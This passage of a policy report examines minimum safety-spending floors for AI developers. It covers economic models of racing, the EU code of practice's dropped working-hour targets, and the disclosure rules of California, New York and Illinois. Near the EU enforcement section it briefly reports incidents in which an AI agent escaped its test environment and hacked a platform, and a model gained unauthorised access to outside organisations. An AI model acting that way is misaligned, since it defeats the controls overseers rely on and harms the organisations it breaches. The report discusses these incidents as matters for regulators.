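Gan's model of the three companies comes closest to testing a spending floor. It covers AI's advance from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then requires every company to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety and lets each choose how much goes to capabilities. The third column converts the results into safety shares of AI R&D.

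| Computing power reserved for safety | Computing power companies give to capabilities | Safety share of AI R&D | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 9% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 15% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 25% | 54% |

The floor lowers the risk, but companies respond by racing harder. In the last row they leave nothing for customers, which is unrealistic and happens because the model leaves out the revenue customers bring in. Gan finds that with safety left at 5 percent, a common limit on capabilities work that delayed the end of the period by at most a year would lower the risk to 47 percent. This is only slightly lower than the risk under the 25 percent floor.

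A floor defined as a share of AI R&D should leave less room for this response. Under a one-third floor, Company X must spend $1 on safety for every $2 it spends on capabilities, so the floor works like a 50 percent tax on capabilities spending, except that the money goes to the company's own safety budget. The companies in Gan's model face no such penalty, because they can take the extra computing power from customers.

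Racing harder is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of it by Robert Trager and four co-authors. Suppose Company X discovers a cheap method that halves the danger of a given AI system. It can release the same system at half the risk, or a more powerful one at the old risk, and competition pushes it towards the second. In some versions of the model, this cancels the whole benefit. But if companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, cheaper safety reduces the danger because they can't respond by building more powerful ones. A net increase in danger requires assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

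Gan estimates that faster development would cancel only part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because companies speed up in the model, it falls only to 66 percent. These percentages all depend on the borrowed starting risk and other invented inputs, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

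The effect of a minimum also depends on which companies it covers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general system and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for medical use. A weak safety standard on the specialist alone can make the product less safe, because the developer can cut its effort and leave the specialist to reach the minimum. Well-chosen standards on both companies can leave both better off. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find the backfiring effect in a model with more competition among the specialists, but agrees that the developer may invest too little, because it captures only part of the benefit. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and assumes perfect enforcement.

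### Liability, taxes and public funding

Liability addresses the cause of underspending. If Company X had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have every reason to find the right amount of safety spending and to spend the money well, so nobody else would need to set the amount. But the worst harms are the hardest to make companies pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or difficult to trace. A company that could pay at most $50 billion would also have no financial reason to care whether an accident cost $50 billion or $5 trillion. For catastrophic risks, the main advantage of a spending floor over liability is that it does not depend on anyone collecting damages afterwards.

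A tax on capabilities work makes racing more expensive. At 10 percent, Company X would owe $837 million on its current $8.37 billion of other AI R&D, which is more than it now spends on safety. Jones raises a related idea, a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, though this would also tax safety work that uses chips. Jensen and colleagues find that in a race between identical developers, more expensive computing power helps only if θ > α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

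If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling all computing power lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16 percent, so a tax that reduces both safety and capabilities work makes AI safer. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling raises those odds by about 19 percent, and the same tax makes AI less safe. A tax on capabilities work alone avoids much of this problem, but the tax authority must distinguish that work from safety work, as it would to enforce a minimum for safety spending.

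Public funding addresses a different market failure, in which one company pays for a safety discovery and its rivals can use it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this and the large upfront cost probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. A spending minimum would not fix this if companies met it with work useful only for their own products. Government grants can pay for research that benefits everyone, but they do nothing to slow the race between companies. Companies may also respond to the added safety by taking more risks, which would offset part of the gain.

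Subsidies to particular companies are riskier. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy to one developer can make the race more dangerous, whereas one so large that rivals can't catch up makes AI safer because the developer can be careful without losing its lead. A government giving the larger subsidy would be choosing the winner, which few governments would want to do.

A government could combine these instruments by taxing capabilities work, spending the revenue on shared safety research and still holding companies liable for ordinary accidents. The case for adding a minimum spending requirement is strongest where the government cannot collect damages for the harm and wants safety work done by people with access to the developer's unreleased models.

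### What would make one-third the right answer

Two results in this literature are close to one-third, but neither supports spending one-third of an R&D budget on safety. Jones's 29.5 percent is a share of GDP. The other result comes from computer security research, where Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents. Because the limit is a maximum based on expected losses, $3 billion of safety spending could make sense for Company X only if its expected losses were above $8 billion, whatever its R&D budget.

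Suppose the benefit to society from AI R&D is proportional to S^a × C^b, where S is safety spending, C is capabilities spending, and a and b measure how strongly the benefit responds to each. For any fixed budget, the best safety share is a/(a + b). In this example, one-third is the best share only if b is twice a. If a and b are equal, the best share is one-half, and if b is nine times a, it is one-tenth. Researchers have many measurements of how performance improves with computing power, but Jensen and colleagues found far fewer for safety, all from a handful of benchmarks, and nobody has measured a for preventing a catastrophe.

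Uncertainty about how well safety research works is not necessarily a reason to wait before setting a safety share. Gan's paper on allocating computing power compares shares fixed before anyone knows how well the research works with shares chosen afterwards. In the cases Gan tests, fixing the share early works nearly as well as choosing it later, unless safety work also advances capabilities, as a good deal of developers' work does. The models give legislators a fairly good reason to think that competing developers will spend too little on safety, but no way to choose between a minimum of 15 percent and one of 33 percent.

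## The EU code of practice: from targets for working hours to "appropriate resources"

In December 2024 the experts drafting the EU's code of practice proposed that developers of the most advanced models spend stated percentages of their working hours on particular safety tasks. By March 2025 they had dropped the percentages, and the code that companies now sign calls for "appropriate" resources instead.

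Most of the code's safety chapter concerns "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Article 55 of the act requires the companies behind these models to assess and reduce such risks but does not mention staff, money or chips, and the code supplies the detail.

The AI Office chose independent experts to write the code. Bengio, who had asked companies a year earlier to spend one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, chaired the group on technical safeguards. A different group, led by Matthias Samwald, wrote the part on risk assessment, which included the targets for working hours.

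### The three targets

Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), companies would have promised to give the people testing their models enough time and computing power, to do "significant amounts" of exploratory work, and to allocate resources for managing risk at executive and board level. The draft set no numerical targets for these commitments, and the drafters explained that they had not yet had time to write detailed indicators.

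They added the indicators a month later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). Three of them concerned working hours:

| Safety task | Target | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation in tests for the highest risk tiers | 75% | engineering hours on the company's largest non-safety project |
| Elicitation in tests for lower risk tiers | 33% | the same project |
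| Exploratory safety research | 10% | all research hours |

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a hacking test on its first attempt may pass once engineers give it software tools, better instructions and a hundred more tries. If testers skip elicitation, they will report that the model is harmless even though a criminal who does this work could use it for hacking. Risk tiers are levels of danger that each company defines for itself. Exploratory research looks for dangers that no existing test covers, for example by letting outside experts probe a model freely.

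The 10 percent target applied only to larger firms. The target was zero for small and medium-sized companies and for those that release only open-source models.

These requirements were weak even on paper. The drafters headed them "Potential Key Performance Indicators" and called them preliminary. The code was voluntary, and the indicators were meant to track whether a company was keeping its broader commitments, so a company at 60 percent instead of 75 would not have broken any law. The drafters also wanted to recognise cheaper methods that made models just as safe. Still, this is probably the closest an official text has come to a spending floor for AI safety.

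### What the targets would have required

Suppose a company's largest non-safety project takes 40,000 engineering hours, or about 22 people working for a year. The company would then need 30,000 hours of elicitation for the highest risk tiers and 13,200 for the lower ones.

The exploratory target, 10 percent of research hours, is simpler. A company with 1,000 researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year has 1.8 million research hours, so it would have to spend 180,000 hours on exploratory research, the full-time work of 100 people. Company X has 2,000 research staff and would need 360,000 hours, the work of 200 people. Its safety teams have 300 people, but most of them may be building safeguards or running standard tests. If only 100 do exploratory research, Company X is at 5 percent, half the target.

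That would still be far easier than finding the 667 people needed to spend one-third of staff time on safety, although they could do any kind of safety work.

The elicitation targets are much harder to apply, because their wording allows several readings. The indicator for the highest tiers is an "average percentage" of hours for the evaluations that a company uses as evidence, but the drafters did not explain what to average over. For a company that runs ten such evaluations, the target could be 30,000 hours per evaluation on average or 30,000 hours for all ten together.

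A third reading comes from the commitment that the indicator was supposed to track, in which companies promised to roughly match "the elicitation efforts" spent on their leading non-safety research projects. The commitment uses only the elicitation part of such a project as the benchmark, whereas the indicator seems to use the whole project. If 4,000 of the project's 40,000 hours went into elicitation, such as writing better instructions for the model, 75 percent of that would be only 3,000 hours.

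| Reading of the 75% target | Hours for ten evaluations |
|---|---|
| Each evaluation averages 75% of the whole project | 300,000 |
| All ten together reach 75% of the whole project | 30,000 |
| All ten together reach 75% of the elicitation within the project | 3,000 |

Under the first reading, a company would have to spend seven and a half times as much on testing as on its largest project, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. The other two readings are both reasonable, but the amounts they require differ by a factor of ten.

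The target also depends on where a project begins and ends. A company could split its 40,000-hour project into four equal parts and cut its target from 30,000 hours to 7,500. If it instead counted a year of work by 500 people on its main model as one project, the target would be 675,000 hours. That is a year's work for 375 people, more than Company X's entire safety staff.

The drafters could have fixed most of these problems by counting the total hours per model and defining a project as all the work on that model before release. But when engineers improved a model's instructions for both safety tests and products, an auditor would still have had to decide how many of their hours counted as safety work.

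### The case against the targets and the case for them

Microsoft made a detailed objection. On 10 February 2025, its German subsidiary sent Germany's economy ministry a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. The German parliament's lobby register lists it under *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). The paper has no named author, so others may have helped write it.

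According to the paper, committing companies to "a specific percentage of engineering hours" could lock in today's methods of assessing risk. Companies would have less reason to invent better techniques or to automate work such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The paper instead recommends defining the result and letting each company choose its methods.

The point about automation is good, but weaker against a ratio than against a fixed number of hours. If automation halves the hours for both safety testing and the company's largest project, they go from 30,000 and 40,000 to 15,000 and 20,000, and the ratio is still 75 percent. The ratio falls only if the company automates safety testing faster than its other work. If testing drops to 15,000 hours and the project still takes 40,000, the ratio is 37.5 percent, even though the company tests as thoroughly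 as before. That makes the ratio a bad rule, at least for companies that are good at automating their tests.

The case for judging results is less convincing here, because a company that puts too little effort into elicitation underestimates what its model can do and gets a reassuring score. Outsiders may notice the mistake only when someone gets the released model to do what it failed to do in testing. Counting hours is crude, but a regulator can do it before release.

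The drafters gave the main defence of the targets in the second draft. They wanted to reduce the risk of underestimating a model and to match what people trying to misuse it could realistically achieve. Testers therefore need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to notice when a software bug or a refusal has lowered a score. Comparing the resources for this work with those for a company's leading commercial or research project is a sensible way to judge whether the company takes it seriously. A company that assigns its best engineers to a product for a year and two people to safety tests for a week is treating the tests as a much lower priority.

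This explains the comparison but not the numbers. If the aim was to match other projects, the natural target would have been 100 percent, and the drafters did not explain why they chose 75. They also did not explain how they arrived at the 33 and 10 percent figures.

The drafters also had doubts about this kind of rule. One of their principles was to avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics", and hours are a proxy for good testing. In the part on safeguards, they preferred to judge outcomes because a fixed list of measures could become outdated or even harmful. The same reasoning could apply to fixed percentages of hours.

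### How the targets disappeared

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, less than three months after the second (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) says the drafters left out the performance indicators and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments", and that readers should not expect indicators in the final code.

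The drafters gave no reason specific to working hours. Their general aims for the draft were to streamline, clarify and simplify the code, and they dropped every indicator in it, including those on copyright, cybersecurity and whistleblowing. They may have found the numbers unworkable or just wanted a shorter document, so the removal does not show that they had decided against measuring safety work in hours.

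It also does not show that Microsoft got its way. The drafters received 336 responses to the second draft, and Microsoft sent its paper to a national ministry almost four weeks after the deadline for comments. On a related point, Microsoft had objected to promising outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, but the final code includes a version of that promise.

Replacing the targets with reporting commitments amounted to exchanging a soft spending floor for a disclosure rule. Twelve digital trade associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, and still found its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

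### "Appropriate resources" in the final code

The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the full text. Measure 8.2, the general provision on resources, requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. Those resources must be "appropriate" for the risks and include people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

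The code requires adequate resources, and the only amount it clearly rules out is zero, since a company that gave its risk managers no computing power would be missing one of the required items. Whether a larger amount is enough depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A company can meet this standard by following best practice, following the state of the art, or doing something more innovative.

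Best practice, in turn, means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best. Suppose Company X and all its rivals have safety shares of about 7 percent. Company X could point to its rivals as evidence that its $630 million is normal. But if competition makes every developer spend too little, as the economic models predict, a comparison with rivals builds that shortfall into the standard. The AI Office could reply that a normal level of spending is not necessarily suitable. It would have a better case if it could show a failure, such as a test that the company cut short because its evaluators ran out of computing time.

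Measure 8.2 also leaves out part of what a safety budget pays for. It covers people with assigned responsibilities for overseeing, managing, monitoring or checking systemic risk. That probably includes a team that blocks requests for help with weapons, but it may not include a team studying how to control future models. The 2023 and 2024 calls to spend one-third on safety were largely about such research.

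Appendix 3.4 is more specific about testing. Evaluation teams must have adequate computing budgets, including for long runs and repeats, and adequate staffing and engineering support. They must also have enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

That number measures calendar time rather than effort. One person working eight hours a day for 20 days puts in 160 hours, and a team of 50 puts in 8,000. Reaching the 30,000 hours in the earlier example would take about 188 people. So a company can comply with the 20-day figure and still do a small fraction of the work that the second draft might have required.

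The standard for elicitation also changed. Companies now have to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the ways customers are likely to use it, rather than their own leading projects. This is arguably a better standard, because a model's danger depends on what attackers can do with it, not on how many engineers its developer assigned to other projects.

For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, the code describes outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working for four months put in about 6,000 hours. The drafters could have used this description to justify a minimum of 6,000 hours of elicitation for the most serious risks, but the final code has no such minimum.

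### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

The safety chapter binds only companies that choose to sign it. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

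A company that does not sign the code must still obey the AI Act, but it must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta, which did not sign, therefore still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it has not promised "appropriate resources". In return for that promise, signatories gain legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the act, so signatories are not fully protected.

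The act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the four main powers the office has had since 2 August 2026: demanding documents and information (Article 91), evaluating a model and obtaining access to it (Article 92), ordering corrective measures (Article 93) and imposing fines (Article 101).

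The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If Company X had a turnover of $20 billion, it could be fined $600 million, nearly as much as it now spends on safety. Under Article 101, the AI Office can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information or for answering it with false or incomplete figures. A company could therefore be fined for reporting a made-up safety budget, even though having a small one is not an offence.

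Company X might prefer paying a $600 million fine once to spending another $2.37 billion on safety every year. But in September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that the AI Office could also restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing the European market would cost most developers far more than any fine.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about an eighth of Company X's safety staff, and the unit has to deal with every developer in the market.

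On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) describes them from the perspective of a lawyer who represents AI companies.

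OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how customers use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the act covers the incidents. None of these reports mentions a question about safety budgets, and the AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone by early December 2026.

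### What a signatory must disclose, and to whom

The final code's most direct disclosure rule on resources is in Measure 7.3. Before releasing a model, a company writes a Model Report for the AI Office on the model's risks and how it has dealt with them. The report must describe the access and other resources the company gave its own evaluation teams and outside evaluators. The outside evaluators may send their part to the AI Office directly, which is a useful check on a company that overstates what it gave them.

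A description need not contain figures. Suppose 40 of Company X's 300 safety staff run evaluations. Company X could write that a team of specialists had six weeks and all the computing power it requested, and this might well satisfy Measure 7.3. It would not have to mention the resources of the other 260. The report must describe the safeguards that some of them build, but it need not include what those safeguards cost.

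The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim report, which does not have to cover resources. For its most capable models, a company generally has to send an updated report every six months, so the AI Office will build up a series of these descriptions from each developer. Smaller companies may give less detail.

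Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep records that the AI Office can ask to see, including details of evaluations and safeguards, and the key decisions in managing systemic risk. Doubling or halving the testing budget would seem to be such a decision, although budgets are not on the list.

The public gets much less information. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report has to include the main results of the risk assessment and a high-level description of the safeguards, but it does not have to cover resources. Under the second draft, which was somewhat more demanding, companies would have published the reports themselves or similar documents, with redactions.

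| Information about Company X | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Resources given to evaluation teams | description in each Model Report | not required |
| Key decisions on managing systemic risk | on request | not required |
| Results of risk assessment, and safeguards | in full | summary, if necessary |
| Total safety resources ($630 million) | only if the AI Office asks and needs the figure | not required |
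| Safety share (7%) | only if the AI Office asks and needs the figure | not required |
| Minimum amount or share | none | none |

The AI Office could obtain better figures without a new law. Article 91 lets it request information needed to assess compliance, and it could argue that it cannot judge whether resources are appropriate without knowing how large they are. It could send every signatory the same short form, asking for the staff hours and computing power behind each evaluation and for the company's total safety resources. The answers would let it compare companies, which is hard to do from prose descriptions. But the act obliges it to keep business secrets confidential, so the public would probably still not learn how much each company spends on safety.

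## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states that regulate frontier AI, collect even less information about safety resources than the EU does. Their laws make large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but Company X could comply with all three without disclosing that it spends $630 million on safety.

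The laws share most of their wording. Their strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. Much of what a developer might call safety work, such as reducing racial bias, is unrelated to these risks.

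### California's SB 53

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checking whether a model has reached them
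3. applying safeguards based on those checks
4. reviewing the checks and the adequacy of the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using outside evaluators
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that these processes happen
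10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

All ten items concern methods, not amounts. "Adequacy" in item 4 refers to the safeguards, not the resources behind them. Item 9 comes closest to covering resources, because it is hard to explain how a company makes sure work gets done without mentioning who does it. But Company X could satisfy item 9 by naming a responsible executive, a review committee and a reporting line to the board, without stating that 300 people work on safety or that 400 did last year. Item 5 would require it to explain how it uses outside evaluators, but not to disclose that it pays them $35 million.

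A developer also publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Most of it is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, any other steps they took under the framework, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company could express that extent in days or dollars, but it would probably be enough to say that two firms tested the model for biological and cyber risks.

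Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries cover risks rather than resources, so the office would not learn from them that a developer had halved the team that makes the assessments.

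Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If California added resource figures to the framework, Company X would probably redact the $5.5 billion it spends on computing power, but it would have more trouble arguing that its 7 percent safety share is a trade secret.

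### Lying about a safety share

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose Company X announces that it spends a third of its AI R&D budget on preventing catastrophes, while its managers know the true figure is 7 percent. The announcement looks like a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, and the company could hardly claim it was made in good faith. The attorney general would have to show that the falsehood was material, but a figure inflated nearly fivefold should be material.

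More realistic claims are harder to punish. Company X could announce that 15 percent of its "research effort" goes into safety, which is true if it counts staff but not if it counts money or chips. This would mislead some readers, but the company could argue that counting people is reasonable. It could also claim to spend a third on "responsible AI", a category that includes bias testing and parental controls. That is probably not a statement about catastrophic risk, so the ban might not apply even if the accounting were generous. A promise to reach one-third next year would be safer for the company than either claim, because breaking a promise it had meant to keep would not make the promise a false statement.

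The ban probably covers invented figures but not generous counting, which is the more likely problem. A disclosure rule with defined categories would help. If a heading were defined as money, for example, a company that counted anything else to reach 15 percent would be reporting a false figure.

A safety share would have more legal force inside the framework, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework. If Company X committed there to spending at least 15 percent of its AI R&D budget on safety, the state could enforce that minimum. The company could still lower the minimum by publishing a new framework and a justification within 30 days. Even so, the risk of enforcement gives a company's lawyers good reason to keep such numbers out of the framework.

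### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten matters almost word for word. One difference is that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. That could help the state reject a vague paragraph on governance, but a developer could still describe its reporting lines in detail without disclosing a budget.

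New York has the same ban on false statements as California, with the same good-faith exception, and the same rules on redaction. It also requires the same transparency reports and confidential summaries. The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

The act's introductory findings go further than its rules. They call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and state that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The second finding would be something like an adequacy duty if it were a rule. Findings are not binding, but this one could help the state defend a stricter rule later.

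New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and contact people, and a privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Developers do not have to include what they spend on safety.

Developers pay for their own supervision. The department divides the cost of administering the act among them in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on revenue or number of models. If supervision cost $10 million a year and five developers split it equally, Company X would pay $2 million, or 0.3 percent of its current safety spending. This safety-related spending is compulsory, but it funds the supervisor rather than the company's own safety work, and the amount depends on the office's costs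 rather than on how dangerous the models are.

The most promising provision for resource disclosure is the New York office's power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would serve safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. The list is explicitly open-ended, so New York could probably require developers to disclose a safety share without a new law, though a company could object that a budget is a different kind of information from the examples. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to do the same.

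### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It contains the same ten matters, the same kind of registration and the same pro rata fees. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

The audit could cover resources, at least indirectly. The auditor has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. A manager with no staff or budget is not empowered, so a diligent auditor could reasonably ask what resources those managers have. The developer must provide all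 materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include budgets and staff lists.

However, the auditor measures the company largely against its own framework. If Company X commits in its framework to having ten specialists test each model for four weeks, and the auditor finds that two people spent three days on it, the auditor has to describe the deviation in the report. If Company X commits only to "rigorous testing", two people for three days might be enough. The auditor can recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether a safety share of 7 percent is too low.

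Even if the auditor collects resource figures, the public may not see them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Company X could redact its budgets as trade secrets if it had to explain only what kind of information it had removed.

The audit is a safety service that Illinois requires developers to buy. The law sets no minimum price or number of hours, but it protects the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early.

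Employees could also give the state information about resources. Illinois and California protect staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This might well protect an employee who reported that Company X had cut its testing team from 40 people to four just before releasing a dangerous model, but probably not one who reported only that the safety share was 7 percent, because a small budget does not breach the law.

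### What legislators considered and dropped

There is no sign that these laws ever contained a resource disclosure requirement. The vetoed SB 1047 of 2024 was much stricter than SB 53. It would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and reasonable safeguards subject to outside audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee the models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists these provisions of SB 1047 and mentions no duty to report safety spending or to spend a minimum amount. Governor Gavin Newsom's stated objection was that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing, so resources do not seem to have been part of the dispute.

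The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish "the time and extent" of the access they gave outside evaluators before release, along with any restrictions they placed on the evaluators. Readers could have compared companies on one resource, time, for example if one gave its evaluators six weeks and another gave them three days. The law that passed requires developers to disclose only the extent of the evaluators' involvement.

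By September, legislators had weakened the bill in many other ways. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also simplified the required disclosures and stopped requiring developers to publish their assessments of internal use. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists these changes without mentioning safety budgets. It calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

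Advocates also failed to get audits into New York's law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. CSIS finds that across the states it studied, the strictest bills failed and the bills that became law resembled what the industry already did. This helps explain why the laws don't require developers to disclose their safety resources. Developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so a law could require this without much resistance, but they did not routinely publish safety budgets.

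### The federal proposals of 2026

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes more disclosure than any state requires. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, certify every year that they had followed their safety framework, and name the executive responsible for it. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the risk report. None of these documents would have to disclose the developer's safety resources, and the proposal gives cost as an example of the confidential details that evaluators may not reveal.

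Anthropic proposes something close to an adequacy duty, but only for evaluators' time and access. If an evaluator had too little of either to do the job properly, the responsible agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. The proposal does not define "sufficient", just as the EU code does not define "appropriate", but it is more specific about the consequences.

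The clearest mention of safety resources is in a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The board's duties would include making recommendations on "appropriate financial and other resourcing" for developers' safety and security research. It could recommend a percentage, an amount for each new model, or only general principles.

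Developers could ignore the recommendation. The bill would fine them at least $100,000 a day for releasing a model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it, but not for spending too little on safety. Some of the board's members would be experts from the developers, who would know what safety work costs but might prefer to recommend a low figure. The bill's provisions on the board also don't require developers to give it their spending figures, so it might have to judge whether a company's spending is appropriate without knowing how much the company spends.

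ARI's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would collect more numbers than any other proposal. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how much of their research AI systems had taken over. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. The public would get summaries for the safety category only, because ARI considers it less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the others.

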